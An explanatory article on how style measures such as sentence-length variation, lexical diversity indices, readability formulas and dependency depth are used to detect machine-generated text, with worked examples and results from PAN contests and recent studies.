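# Style measures for detecting machine-generated text, and what they add to word and n-gram statistics

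## What are style measures, and how does a detector use them?

A style measure is a number that describes how a text is written rather than what it is about. Examples include the average sentence length and the share of words that are pronouns. Stylometry, the study of these numbers, began as a way to work out who wrote a disputed text. Researchers now also use it to tell human writing from the output of large language models (LLMs), the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT.

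In the simplest version of the task, a detector decides whether a person or a model wrote a given text. PAN, a workshop series on authorship and text forensics, runs a yearly public contest on this task under the name "Voight-Kampff". Teams submit software, and the organisers run it on texts the teams have not seen. In 2024 every item was a pair with exactly one human text, so a detector only had to pick the more human of the two. The next edition moved to single texts, which a detector can compare only with what it learned beforehand. *Overview of the “Voight-Kampff” Generative AI Authorship Verification Task* (Bevendorff, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes this version as harder and closer to real use.

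In a second version of the task, the detector identifies which model wrote the text. Przystalski, Argasiński and colleagues (2025), in *Stylometry recognizes human and LLM-generated texts in short samples*, trained a classifier to sort passages of about ten sentences into seven classes, one for Wikipedia and one for each of six language models. It reached a Matthews correlation of 0.87, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Huang, Chen and Shu (2024), in the survey *Authorship Attribution in the Era of LLMs*, treat text that people and models wrote together as another separate problem.

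### From disputed authors to machines

The Polish philosopher Wincenty Lutosławski set out the basics of stylometry in 1890 and used them to put Plato's dialogues in order of composition. Stylometry's best-known early success came in the 1960s, when Frederick Mosteller and David Wallace settled the authorship of twelve disputed *Federalist Papers*, largely by comparing how often small grammatical words appeared. Such work is based on the assumption that writers have habits they don't pay attention to, and that these habits persist when the topic changes.

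Authorship methods can be extended to machine text by treating each model as an author with its own habits. *Overview of the “Voight-Kampff” Generative AI Authorship Verification Task* (Bevendorff, Wiegmann and colleagues, 2024) frames detection as an authorship problem on this basis, which let the task's organisers draw on decades of earlier work. The analogy is useful but imperfect. The organisers also adapted two older authorship methods by cutting each text in half and comparing the halves, assuming that machine text resembles itself more than human text does. Both methods finished in the lower part of the results table. A model's habits can also change with its instructions. In the 2025 contest, telling a model to write like a seven-year-old got most of its texts past the detectors.

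### Four kinds of evidence

A detector can draw four kinds of evidence from this very short text: "The bus was late again. I waited in the rain, and the rain got into my shoes. Nobody else spoke."

Word and n-gram statistics are counts of particular words, or of runs of n words or characters ("in the rain" is a run of three words). Raw counts favour words that turn up everywhere, so most systems reweight them with TF-IDF, short for term frequency–inverse document frequency. In its basic form the weight of a word in a text is

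count in this text × log(number of texts in the collection ÷ number of texts containing the word).

Suppose the collection holds 1,000 texts, of which 50 contain "rain" and all contain "the". "Rain" occurs twice in the example, so its weight is 2 × log(20), or about 6.0. "The" occurs three times, but its weight is 3 × log(1), which is zero. Common software smooths the formula so that such words keep a little weight. PAN's baseline is a simple classifier that uses the top thousand TF-IDF n-grams of length one to four. By the organisers' count, only 8 of the 24 teams beat it in 2025.

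Document-level style measures give one value for the whole text. The example has 20 words in three sentences, so its mean sentence length is 6.7 words. *Writerslogic at PAN 2026* (Condrey, 2026) used 44 style measures, including measures of vocabulary, sentence structure, readability, punctuation and linking words. One of them is how much a standard compression program can shrink the text, which roughly indicates how repetitive the text is.

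Predictability features record the probability that a language model assigns to each word in the text given the words before it, such as the probability of "spoke" after "Nobody else". The usual summary is perplexity, the exponential of the average negative log-probability. A perplexity of 20 means that predicting each word was, on average, as uncertain as choosing among 20 equally likely words. Binoculars, another of PAN's baselines, measures predictability with two related language models instead of one.

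The last kind is a representation that a neural network has learned. The network turns the text into a long list of numbers, none of which measures a named feature such as sentence length. Further training on labelled examples adjusts the network until those numbers separate the classes. Thorat (2026), in *Team DACTYL at PAN 2026*, trained ModernBERT-large this way, added a step to correct its scores, and came second in that year's contest with a mean score of 0.974 out of 1.

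Of the 21 teams that described their 2025 systems, 13 used learned representations, 7 used style measures, 3 used predictability and 3 used word frequencies; some used more than one. The share of systems using style measures rose from 17% in 2024 to 33%. Condrey's system combined all four kinds of feature and placed seventh, with a mean score of 0.887, so combining them does not guarantee a top ranking.

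Word statistics and style measures overlap more than this list suggests. In *StylOch at PAN*, Ochab, Matias and colleagues (2025) use "stylometric" for several thousand frequencies of dictionary forms, part-of-speech sequences and grammatical links. Many of these are effectively word counts. A good result for such features therefore doesn't show whether a measure like mean sentence length would improve a classifier that already uses word statistics.

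### From a text to a probability

The first step is to split the text into words and sentences. Software does this well on ordinary prose but less well on other kinds of text. Przystalski and colleagues had to discard several texts with absurd sentence counts, mostly because the program mishandled lists.

Next come the measures themselves. Many need only counting. *Can Humans Detect AI?* (2026) gives typical definitions:

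- Type-token ratio is the number of distinct words divided by the total number of words. The example has 17 distinct words in 20, which gives 0.85.
- Mean sentence length is words divided by sentences, here 20 ÷ 3.
- The standard deviation of sentence length captures how much the rhythm varies. The three sentences have 5, 12 and 3 words, for a standard deviation of 3.9.
- The first-person rate counts "I", "my", "we" and so on per 1,000 words. Two in 20 makes 100.

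The text is now the vector (0.85, 6.7, 3.9, 100), an ordered list of numbers. Because the scales differ so much, researchers usually standardise each value by subtracting that measure's average across the training texts and dividing by its standard deviation. If the training texts averaged 30 first-person words per 1,000 with a standard deviation of 35, the example's 100 would become (100 − 30) ÷ 35 = +2.0.

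A classifier then turns the vector into a score. The simplest in common use is logistic regression, which multiplies each standardised measure by a learned weight, adds the results to get a total s, and converts s to a score between 0 and 1 with the formula 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−s)). Shan, Lee and Hao (2026), in *AI Writers Have a Consistent Stylometric Footprint, but AI Editors Do Not*, used logistic regression with 14 measures, training on 80% of the texts and testing on the other 20%. The table shows the calculation for the example with invented weights, where a positive contribution points towards a machine.

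| Measure | Value | Standardised | Weight | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Type-token ratio | 0.85 | +0.5 | +0.8 | +0.4 |
| Mean sentence length | 6.7 | −1.5 | +0.4 | −0.6 |
| Standard deviation of sentence length | 3.9 | −0.5 | −0.6 | +0.3 |
| First-person words per 1,000 | 100 | +2.0 | −0.9 | −1.8 |
| Total | | | | −1.7 |

A total of −1.7 corresponds to a probability of 0.15 that a machine wrote the text. Twenty words are too few for a reliable verdict, but the arithmetic is the same for a text of 2,000 words.

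Other classifiers replace the weighted sum. A decision tree applies a series of yes-or-no tests, such as whether the mean sentence length is above 18. A random forest averages many such trees, each grown on a random sample of the texts and measures. Boosted trees, such as LightGBM and XGBoost, are added one at a time, each correcting the errors of those before it. Unlike plain logistic regression, trees can use combinations of measures, for example by treating long sentences as a sign of machine text only when the vocabulary is also narrow. A support vector machine (SVM), the classifier in PAN's TF-IDF baseline, finds the boundary that leaves the widest gap between the two classes.

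Whichever classifier a detector uses, its score looks like a probability but may not be calibrated. If a detector is calibrated, about 80% of the texts that score 0.8, for example, are machine-generated. Thorat warns that detectors often aren't calibrated, so a score of 0.97 doesn't necessarily mean a 97% chance that the text is machine-generated.

### How to read the scores

To make a decision, the user picks a threshold. PAN's *Voight-Kampff Generative AI Detection 2026* (2026) sets it at 0.5 and lets a detector output exactly 0.5 for undecided cases. The usual scores can be defined using a sample result from the same page, in which the detector wrongly flagged 66 of 1,277 human texts and missed 27 of 2,312 machine texts.

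Accuracy is the share of correct decisions, here 97.4%. The false positive rate is the share of human texts that the detector flags as machine text, here 66 out of 1,277, or 5.2%. The false negative rate is the share of machine texts that it misses, here 1.2%. Precision is the share of flagged texts that are machine text, and recall is the share of machine texts that the detector catches. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, so it is low if either one is low. With machine text as the target class, F1 is 0.980, and with human text as the target class, it is 0.963. Macro F1 is the average of the two, 0.972.

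AUC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, does not depend on a threshold. It is the chance that a randomly chosen machine text scores higher than a randomly chosen human one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect.

These scores can disagree badly. One neural system in the 2025 contest had a respectable AUC of 0.864 and a respectable F1 of 0.906 for the machine class, but a false positive rate of 100%. It ranked texts reasonably well, but its threshold was so far off that it labeled every human text as machine-generated. Macro F1, which averages the F1 scores of the two classes, would have revealed the problem. The F1 for the human class was zero, so the average could not have exceeded 0.5.

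The false positive rate matters most when most writers are honest. Suppose a model wrote 50 of 1,000 student essays. Bevendorff and colleagues report a false positive rate of 10.6% and a false negative rate of 9.3% for the TF-IDF baseline, which would therefore catch about 45 of the 50 machine essays but also flag about 101 of the 950 human ones. About 69% of the flagged essays would be human-written, even though the detector classifies about nine in ten essays of each kind correctly. The winning system, with rates of 0.6% and 1.8%, would flag about 49 machine essays and 6 human ones, so roughly one in ten flagged essays would be human-written. If a model wrote only 10 of the 1,000 essays, that share would rise to more than a third.

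Error rates may well be higher than this on real essays, because they depend on the kind of text. An excerpt from the 1992 Maastricht Treaty was one of the human-written texts that most of the 2025 detectors flagged as possibly machine-generated.

### Why bother, when neural detectors exist?

Accuracy alone gives little reason to use style measures. The 2025 winner, a fine-tuned language model with 14 billion parameters, had a mean score of 0.989, against 0.897 for the boosted trees of Ochab and colleagues. They argue that their method needs less computation and that its decisions are easier to explain, but concede that neural systems generalise better.

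The cost difference is real. Their largest saved classifier takes up less than 4 megabytes, and most of the computing goes into extracting the features rather than training or running the trees. Nor does the method need a language model to score the text. Predictability methods typically do, and, as Shan and colleagues point out, they still do not show which properties of the text gave it away. (Measures that rely on grammar do need a parser, itself a trained model, though a far smaller one.)

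Explaining a score matters most to the person accused. In the worked example, a teacher could tell the student that the low score came mainly from the frequent first-person words, and the student could check the count. For boosted trees, Przystalski and colleagues used Shapley Additive Explanations, which divides each prediction among the features that produced it. They found that individual overused words and more uniform grammar helped identify machine-generated text. Such an explanation shows why a text received its score, but a careful human writer may still have produced the text.

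Word counts share all of these advantages, though, since they take just as little computation, need no language model, and have readable weights. PAN's TF-IDF baseline also outscored Ochab and colleagues' system, 0.922 to 0.897. So the comparison with neural networks is not enough to justify document-level measures. They also need added value, meaning that they improve results on unseen texts when added to a classifier that already uses word counts.

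Readable features also help researchers see when a detector is right for the wrong reasons. In early experiments, Przystalski and colleagues noticed that features involving punctuation tended to reflect how they had cleaned the Wikipedia pages rather than writing style. They excluded punctuation marks, and for the human-or-machine test they also removed 83 features that contained a stray blank space.

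## How is vocabulary variety measured, and do machines use more or fewer different words?

The type-token ratio (TTR) from the worked example above is the simplest measure of lexical diversity, or how varied a text's vocabulary is. (Lexical density, a different measure, is the share of content words such as nouns and verbs.) Many detectors use measures of lexical diversity, but researchers disagree on whether machines or people score higher on them. Part of the disagreement arises because several of the measures change with the length of a text even when the writer's habits stay the same.

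### The measures, worked out on ten words

The sentence "the cat saw the dog and the dog saw me" has 10 tokens (running words) and 6 types (distinct words). "The" occurs three times, "saw" and "dog" twice each, and "cat", "and" and "me" once each. In the table, N is the number of tokens, V the number of types, f the count of a particular type, and p its share of the tokens, f ÷ N. The last column gives the values for the same sentence written twice in a row, which makes 20 tokens but still 6 types.

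| Measure | Formula | Once | Twice |
|---|---|---|---|
| TTR | V ÷ N | 0.60 | 0.30 |
| Root TTR | V ÷ √N | 1.90 | 1.34 |
| Log TTR | log V ÷ log N | 0.78 | 0.60 |
| Hapax share | types used once ÷ N | 0.30 | 0 |
| Twice-used share | types used exactly twice ÷ N | 0.20 | 0.15 |
| Word entropy | −Σ p log₂ p | 2.45 bits | 2.45 bits |
| Yule's K | 10,000 × (Σ f² − N) ÷ N² | 1000 | 1500 |
| Heaps' exponent | slope of log V against log N as the text grows | 0.58 | 0 |
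| Moving-average TTR | mean TTR of all windows of a fixed length (here 5) | 0.83 | 0.84 |
| HD-D | expected TTR of a random sample of fixed size (here 5) | 0.79 | 0.73 |
| MTLD | N ÷ number of stretches over which TTR falls to 0.72 | 10 | 7.7 |
| Repeated bigrams | (all bigrams − distinct bigrams) ÷ all bigrams | 0.11 | 0.53 |
| Repeated trigrams | the same, for runs of three words | 0 | 0.44 |

Detectors often use several of these measures at once. For example, *Interpretable Predictability-Based AI Text Detection* (Skurla, Macko and Simko, 2026) included the measures in the first five rows and the last two. A hapax is a word that occurs only once in the text. Some researchers divide the number of hapaxes by V instead of N, which would change the 0.30 to 0.50, so hapax figures from different papers may not be comparable.

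Entropy is high when a text's tokens are spread evenly over many types. For ten tokens, the maximum is log₂ 10, or 3.32 bits, reached when no word repeats. Writing the sentence twice leaves every word's share unchanged, so the entropy stays at 2.45 bits. Yule's K, by contrast, increases with repetition. It reflects the chance that two tokens picked at random are the same word.

Under Heaps' law, vocabulary grows roughly as V = k × N^β, where V is the number of types, N is the number of words, k is a constant and β is Heaps' exponent. The example has 4 types after five words and 6 after ten, so between those points β = log(6 ÷ 4) ÷ log(10 ÷ 5) = 0.58. The second copy of the sentence adds no new words, so the exponent there is zero.

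Moving-average TTR slides a window along the text one word at a time and averages the TTRs of all the windows. The first window of the example, "the cat saw the dog", has 4 types in 5 words, and the average over all six windows is 0.83. HD-D uses random samples instead of windows, so it ignores word order. For each type, it calculates the probability that a sample of s tokens contains that type at least once. If the type occurs f times in a text of N tokens, this probability is 1 − C(N − f, s) ÷ C(N, s), where C(N, s) is the number of ways to choose s tokens from N. HD-D is the sum of these probabilities divided by s, which is usually 42.

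MTLD, the measure of textual lexical diversity, is the average length of a stretch of text before its TTR drops to a set threshold. *PSI-Bench* (2026) gives the usual version, with a threshold of 0.72. The software reads forward and recomputes the TTR at each word. In the example, the TTR falls to 5 ÷ 7 = 0.71 at the seventh word, which completes one stretch, and the count starts again. An incomplete stretch at the end counts as a fraction, (1 − TTR) ÷ 0.28, which is 0 here because the last three words are all different. Dividing the ten tokens by one stretch gives 10. The software then repeats the process backwards from the end of the text and averages the two results.

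In the example, only the bigram "the dog" occurs more than once, so 1 of the 9 bigrams is a repeat. This proportion is one minus the TTR of the bigrams. Researchers also report the bigram TTR itself, calling it the "distinct" score. *User Simulation with Large Language Models for Evaluating Task-Oriented Dialogue* (2023) points out that this score is likely to have the same problem with length as ordinary TTR.

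### Why longer texts look less varied

Almost every word in an opening sentence is new. As the text goes on, "the", "of" and the words of the topic repeat, and new words appear more and more slowly. Dividing Heaps' law by N gives a TTR of k × N^(β − 1), which falls as N grows whenever β is below 1. With k = 5 and β = 0.6, a text of 100 words has 79 distinct words and a TTR of 0.79, while a text of 1,000 words by the same writer has about 315 distinct words and a TTR of 0.32.

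Root TTR and log TTR are early attempts to correct for text length, and each works only in a special case. Root TTR stays constant only if β is exactly 0.5. With the values above, it rises by about a quarter with each tenfold increase in text length. Log TTR stays constant only if k is exactly 1, and with the same values it falls from 0.95 at 100 words to 0.83 at 1,000.

Yule's K would stay roughly constant as a text grew if its words were drawn at random from a fixed stock. K jumps to 1500 in the table because copying a sentence isn't random drawing. Copying doesn't change entropy, but real texts bring in new words as they grow, so their entropy tends to rise. The entropy of a text of N words can't exceed log₂ N, which is 6.6 bits for 100 words and 10.0 for 1,000. Longer texts therefore tend to have lower TTR and higher entropy.

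The other three measures compare windows of the same length, samples of the same size, or stretches of text that end at the same TTR. When MTLD's designers tested it against older indices, it was the only one that did not vary with text length. They still advised using several indices together, because some of them captured different information.

These corrections depend on their settings. Moving-average TTR needs a window of constant length, but one of the two versions in *Automatic Identification of Alzheimer's Disease using Lexical Features extracted from Language Samples* (2023) uses a window one-tenth as long as the text, so text length affects the score again. MTLD becomes unstable on short texts, as the fall from 10 to 7.7 in the table illustrates. *Text Complexity Classification Based on Linguistic Information* (2020) cites a minimum of about 100 tokens, from a study of speech by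 20 learners of English, but uses 30 because some of its texts were shorter than 100. *PSI-Bench* uses the 100-token minimum.

### Three things called "burstiness"

Shan and colleagues define burstiness as the standard deviation of the word counts in a text divided by their mean. The example's counts of 3, 2, 2, 1, 1 and 1 give 0.75 ÷ 1.67 = 0.45. A high value means that a few words account for much of the text. This version is also related to the diversity measures, since it equals √(V × Σp² − 1), and it tends to rise with text length because V does.

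In many descriptions of AI detectors, burstiness instead means variation in sentence length. Skurla and colleagues also use this measure but call it the "coefficient of variation", the standard deviation of sentence length divided by the mean. For the three sentences about the late bus in the previous section, it is 3.9 ÷ 6.7 = 0.58.

Skurla and colleagues use "burstiness" in a third sense, to mean the clustering of rare words. If an article uses "photosynthesis" five times in one paragraph and never again, the word is bursty, whatever the sentence lengths are. A common measure of clustering is (σ − μ) ÷ (σ + μ), where μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the gaps between successive occurrences of a word. The result is −1 for perfectly even spacing, about 0 for random spacing, and closer to 1 the more the occurrences bunch together. Because the term has several meanings, a claim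 that machine text "has low burstiness" can't be checked without the formula.

### The case that machines vary their words more

Most published comparisons find that machines use a less varied vocabulary than people. Terčon and Dobrovoljc (2025), in *Linguistic Characteristics of AI-Generated Text*, surveyed 44 studies and found this result reported almost universally, citing seven studies for it and two for the opposite. But the evidence comes from a narrow range of models and prompts. About 57% of the 44 studies used GPT-3.5, the model behind the original ChatGPT, and only nine tried more than one prompt.

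Kendro, Maloney and Jarvis (2025), in *Do LLMs produce texts with "human-like" lexical diversity?*, came to the opposite conclusion. They used one essay question from the TOEFL, a test of English for non-native speakers, on whether broad knowledge is better than specialisation, with a minimum length of 250 words. They recruited 240 people online, with equal numbers from four education levels between high school and doctorate. Half were native speakers of English. Four ChatGPT models answered the same question 30 times each.

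The researchers reduced every word to its dictionary form and computed six indices: essay length, number of distinct words, moving-average TTR with a 50-word window, evenness (how equally the tokens are spread over the types), disparity (how many words share a meaning) and dispersion (how often a word recurs within 20 words). The machine essays differed from the human ones on all six, and the researchers interpret every difference as greater diversity in the machine essays.

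The first two of the six measures are weaker evidence because they grow with length, and the machine essays were much longer. Disparity hardly differed, at 1.04 against 1.03, and it is debatable whether a higher value means more variety, since it rises when a text contains more synonyms. Moving-average TTR and dispersion provide strong evidence, as the difference between human and machine accounted for 57% and 61% of their variance. The table shows the averages, with the TTR column calculated by dividing the average number of distinct words by the average length.

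| Writer | Words | Distinct words | TTR | Distinct words per 50-word window | Index of repetition within 20 words |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 273 | 131 | 0.48 | 38.5 | 16.4 |
| ChatGPT-3.5 | 468 | 213 | 0.46 | 41.3 | 8.7 |
| ChatGPT-4 | 543 | 263 | 0.49 | 41.5 | 8.2 |
| ChatGPT-4.5 | 350 | 207 | 0.59 | 44.2 | 5.8 |
| ChatGPT-o4 mini | 501 | 313 | 0.63 | 45.0 | 4.8 |

The row for ChatGPT-3.5 helps explain the conflict in the literature. The model's essays are slightly less varied than the human ones by plain TTR but clearly more varied by moving-average TTR. The two measures disagree only because the model's essays are about 70% longer. A researcher who used plain TTR to compare GPT-3.5 with people, without limiting the length of the model's text, could easily have reported that machines use a less varied vocabulary.

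To test whether the differences hold for single essays, Kendro and colleagues trained a support vector machine on the four indices that do not depend on length. It classified 70 of 72 unseen essays correctly (97.2%). With so few test essays, the true accuracy could be between about 90% and 99%. All the essays answered one question, so the result does not show how well a detector would work on other topics. The same four indices did not distinguish native from non-native speakers (44% correct, where guessing gives 50%) or predict a writer's education (26%, where guessing gives 25%).

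Newer models show the same pattern. *SlopBench* (Roongta, Gaddipati and Huynh, 2026) computed MTLD for emails, essays, social posts and workplace chat from 18 recent models, including Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. Every model scored higher than the human texts in all four categories. Some of the gap may be an artefact, because the human tweets and chat messages were very short and the researchers scored texts of as few as 20 tokens, far below the usual minimum for MTLD.

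Email is the fairest of the four comparisons because the human messages and those requested from the models were similar in length. The human average was 101.5, and the models ranged from 107.3 to 149.8. But the human emails came from the archive of the energy company Enron and were not written in response to the models' prompts. People writing quickly to colleagues may repeat themselves more than they would in a careful reply to a set task.

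Shan and colleagues also found higher TTR and entropy across eight generators, and the result held when they controlled for length. Length alone could hardly explain both increases, because changing a text's length tends to move the two measures in opposite directions.

### The case that machines vary their words less

In *Literary Non-Style in LLM-Generated Text*, Massaro (2026) compared samples of about 31,000 words from two memoirs, which avoids the length problem. One was *The Inner Life of an AI* (2022), a book of ChatGPT's output that Forrest Xiao prompted and assembled. The other was the opening of *The Education of Henry Adams*, a memoir by an American historian. Massaro also compared two collections of about 8 million tokens each, one written by people and the other by various models.

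| Text | Distinct words ÷ all words | Distinct 4-word runs ÷ all 4-word runs |
|---|---|---|
| Henry Adams | 0.151 | 0.989 |
| ChatGPT memoir | 0.074 | 0.756 |
| Human collection | 0.015 | 0.887 |
| Machine collection | 0.006 | 0.688 |

Adams used twice as many different words as ChatGPT and almost never repeated a four-word sequence. The phrase "as an AI" occurs 110 times in the ChatGPT memoir, while the most common three-word phrase in the Adams sample, "he could not", occurs 22 times. In the large collections, "one of the most" appears 2,787 times in the machine text and 870 times in the human text.

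Massaro also measured how steeply frequency falls with rank, by sorting the words from most to least frequent, plotting log frequency against log rank, and fitting a straight line. By Zipf's law, the slope for single words in ordinary text is close to −1. A steeper line means that the most common items take up more of the text. For single words, the slope was −1.02 for Adams and −1.29 for the ChatGPT memoir. For runs of four words, the line was almost flat for Adams (−0.03) but steeper for ChatGPT (−0.35), and the large collections differed in the same direction (−0.18 and −0.38).

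Reducing words to their dictionary forms made almost no difference to the gap, although Massaro had expected it to widen, reasoning that a model's stock phrases vary slightly in grammar. Leaving out items that occur only once did not remove the gap either, which suggests that it does not come from misspellings and other one-off words in the human text.

For comparison, Massaro included Samuel Beckett's *Lessness*, a short prose work that uses 166 different words in its first half and no new ones in its second. Its share of distinct four-word runs is only 0.42. The ChatGPT memoir falls between Beckett and Adams.

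### Variety within a text and across texts

Both findings can be true because they concern different units of text. Kendro and colleagues measured each essay separately, whereas Massaro's collections combine many separate outputs, and the memoir was itself assembled from answers to prompts. Suppose a model writes two essays with 200 distinct words each, 180 of them shared, and a person writes two essays with 150 distinct words each, 60 of them shared. Each machine essay has a larger vocabulary than either human essay, but the two machine essays together contain 220 distinct words and the two human essays contain 240.

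There is good evidence that models repeat themselves from one text to the next. In *Synthetic Eggs in Many Baskets* (2025), vocabulary grew much faster in human data than in model output as more texts were added, as a higher Heaps' exponent would describe. The paper also used Self-BLEU, which measures n-gram overlap between each text and the others in its set. On a scale where higher means less overlap, the human texts scored 89 and the machine texts 80. The machine texts averaged 243 words and the human texts 79. With a Heaps' exponent of 0.6, this difference in length would by itself lower the machine texts' TTR by about a third.

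Part of the cause seems to be instruction tuning, the extra training that teaches a text-continuing model to follow requests. *Are You Sure You're Sure?* (2026) compares explanations of quiz answers written by models before and after this training. Variety across explanations fell for every model on every benchmark, in the largest case from 0.81 to 0.63. Within an explanation, the variety of two-word sequences sometimes rose and sometimes fell.

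Roongta and colleagues found that Mistral Large had middling vocabulary variety within a text, as measured by MTLD, among the 18 models, but tended to begin with the same five words when it answered the same prompt ten times. Its score for repeated openings was 91 out of 100, against a median of 49.

A result from news writing fits the same account, although the measure is different. *More Aligned, Less Diverse?* (Gude, Santos-Ríos and colleagues, 2026) compared opening paragraphs from the *New York Times* with machine versions written from the same headlines. It computed entropy over whole collections of paragraphs, counting grammatical classes of word, such as verbs that need two complements, rather than the words themselves. On this measure, models from 2023 without instruction tuning were more diverse than the journalists, and newer instruction-tuned models were much less diverse than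 the older models. The newer models also received a more explicit prompt, so tuning may not explain the whole drop.

### What else could explain the conflict?

The size of the gap depends on the model. In the essays of Kendro and colleagues, moving-average TTR was about the same for ChatGPT-3.5 and ChatGPT-4 and considerably higher for the two later models. Earlier studies that they review often found that older versions of ChatGPT used a less varied vocabulary than people and newer versions a more varied one. GPT-3.5 is the most common model in the survey by Terčon and Dobrovoljc, and the memoir that Massaro studied dates from 2022, so much of the evidence for poor machine vocabulary comes from models that few people still use. But even ChatGPT-3.5 scored above the human average once the measure was corrected for length, so the age of the model is probably not the only explanation.

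The choice of human writers is harder to assess. Native language and education made no difference among the people Kendro and colleagues recruited, but those people were paid a flat rate, and the researchers suspect that some of them hurried. None of the groups consisted of professional authors, whereas Henry Adams was one. A model can easily use more varied words than a hurried participant and fewer than Adams. Massaro does not report a moving-average TTR for the two memoirs, which would show whether Adams's vocabulary is also more varied within 50-word windows or only over the length of a book.

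Genre explains less than might be expected, at least when a model writes from scratch. The models in *SlopBench* had higher lexical diversity than the human reference texts in all four categories. But *What Are LLMs Doing to Scientific Communication?* (Miletić and Falk, 2026) found lower lexical diversity in scientific passages that a model had revised.

On balance, a single text from a recent chatbot probably has a more varied vocabulary than an ordinary person's text of the same length, while a large set of chatbot texts is more repetitive than a large set of human ones. The repetition across texts consists of particular phrases, such as "as an AI", so a detector that judges one text at a time can learn them directly if it is trained on n-gram counts. Variety within a text does not depend on any particular word, so it is more likely to provide information that n-gram counts miss.

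## Do sentence structure, grammar and readability differ?

Two texts can contain the same words and still differ in sentence length and in how their clauses fit together. Human and machine texts differ on many measures of sentence structure, but the direction of the difference often depends on the kind of writing and on whether the model was instruction-tuned.

### Sentence length and how much it varies

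Researchers often compare texts by the coefficient of variation (CV) of sentence length rather than by the standard deviation, which tends to grow with the mean. Here are two versions of a short passage:

- Version A: It rained, so we ran for cover. But the library had closed for repairs. We stood under a tree; nobody spoke.
- Version B: It rained. So we ran for cover, but the library had closed for repairs; we stood under a tree. Nobody spoke.

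| Measure | Version A | Version B |
|---|---|---|
| Words in each sentence | 7, 7, 7 | 2, 17, 2 |
| Mean sentence length | 7 | 7 |
| Standard deviation | 0 | 7.1 |
| Coefficient of variation | 0 | 1.01 |
| Punctuation marks per 1,000 words | 238 | 238 |
| Flesch reading ease | 86.9 | 86.9 |
| Flesch-Kincaid grade | 2.9 | 2.9 |
| Gunning Fog | 6.6 | 6.6 |

Both versions have the same 21 words in the same order and the same five punctuation marks. Once the text is in lower case, a classifier that counts single words can't tell them apart. Counting runs of words helps only if the software treats punctuation marks as words, so that "rained" followed by a full stop counts as a pair. Variation in sentence length can therefore, in principle, add information to word counts.

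In practice, the gap between people and models in how much sentence length varies may be small. *Can You Detect the Difference?* (2025) reports a mean coefficient of variation (CV) in sentence length of 0.334 for human-written abstracts. For text the models generated themselves, Llama, a conventional model that writes from left to right, averaged 0.307, and LLaDA, a diffusion model that fills in blanks over several passes, averaged 0.184. Llama was about 0.2 standard deviations below the human average and LLaDA about 1.6, so the belief that machine sentences are all about the same length fits LLaDA well but Llama barely at all. When the models rephrased the human abstracts instead, both were about 0.8 standard deviations below the human average.

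*The Misclassification of Autistic Writing as AI-Generated* (2026) found almost the same CV in Reddit posts by people who were probably autistic as in posts by Reddit users in general.

*Temporal Flattening in LLM-Generated Text* (2026) compared 412 human series of texts with 1,236 from models to see how writing habits changed over time. Average sentence length fluctuated more from one text to the next in the human series, and this fluctuation was the most useful feature for a random forest that separated the two. A detector can use this feature only if it has many texts by the same writer.

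Mean sentence length varies by model. In the news paragraphs that Gude and colleagues collected, models from 2023 averaged 18 to 20 tokens per sentence and newer ones 22 to 29. A detector that learned to associate short sentences with machines would do badly on text from the newer models.

### What readability formulas measure

Readability formulas estimate how difficult a text is from the length of its sentences and words:

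- Flesch reading ease = 206.835 − 1.015 × (words per sentence) − 84.6 × (syllables per word)
- Flesch-Kincaid grade = 0.39 × (words per sentence) + 11.8 × (syllables per word) − 15.59
- Gunning Fog = 0.4 × (words per sentence + percentage of words with three or more syllables)

A higher Flesch score means an easier text. The other two scores estimate the years of schooling a reader needs. Both versions of the passage have 28 syllables and two three-syllable words ("library" and "nobody"), so each of the three formulas gives both the same score.

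The two Flesch formulas both combine mean sentence length and syllables per word, but with different weights. An extra 0.1 syllables per word changes the reading-ease score as much as 8.3 extra words per sentence, and the grade as much as 3.0 extra words. If a logistic regression already has both inputs, adding either Flesch score gives it no new information, because it can reproduce the score by adjusting its weights. Gunning Fog is equally redundant if the regression already has mean sentence length and the share of long words. The 14 measures of Shan and colleagues include all three scores.

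Readability scores can still be a convenient summary. *LLM-as-a-Reviewer* (2026) compared human reviews of scientific papers with reviews by 12 models. The human reviews had a Flesch-Kincaid grade of 13.1 and a Fog score of 14.7. Claude Haiku 4.5's reviews were close, at 13.7 and 14.2, while Llama 3.3 70B's scored 25.4 and 25.8.

The paper attributes Llama's scores to long sentences and long words. If its reviews averaged 1.8 to 2.0 syllables per word, a grade of 25.4 would require sentences of about 45 to 50 words. Real prose rarely averages that many, but a faulty sentence splitter can produce such numbers. Suppose a text has nine sentences of 15 words and then a bulleted list of 65 words without full stops. If the splitter reads the list as one sentence, the mean sentence length rises from 15 to 20 words, its CV from 0 to 0.75, and the Flesch-Kincaid grade by about two years. Chatbots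 often write lists, so this error can look like a difference in style.

The formulas are also a poor guide to whether a reader will find a text clear. Miletić and Falk asked 20 language-technology researchers to compare passages from scientific papers with versions that a model had revised. The researchers tended to find the revised versions clearer, even though these used longer words.

### How deep and how long are the grammatical links?

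A dependency parser is a program that links each word in a sentence to the word it depends on, called its head. In "But the library had closed for repairs", "the" depends on "library", which depends on "closed". The main verb, "closed", is linked to an artificial starting point called the root.

Two common measures come from this structure. *Syntactic Complexity Convergence in Dialogue* (2026) defines maximal tree depth as the largest number of links between the root and any word. In the example, the path from the root through "closed" and "library" to "the" has three links. Dependency length is the number of positions between a word and its head. "But" is four positions from "closed", "library" is two from "closed", and the other four links span one position each, for an average of 10 ÷ 6 = 1.67. Some parsers attach "repairs" directly to "closed" instead of to "for", which raises the average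 to 1.83, so figures from different parsers may not be comparable.

The software can also replace each word with its part of speech, turning the example into conjunction, determiner, noun, auxiliary, verb, preposition, noun. It then counts runs of these labels as it does runs of words. It can count chains of dependency links similarly, and some detectors use thousands of such counts.

Machine text usually scores higher than human text on syntactic complexity, according to the survey by Terčon and Dobrovoljc. Five of the studies it covers found a difference, and all four that reported a direction found machine text more complex. But *Summarization is Not Dead Yet* (2026) found deeper dependency trees in human summaries than in machine ones. Longer sentences generally have deeper trees and longer dependency links, so a comparison that ignores sentence length may only be measuring sentence length.

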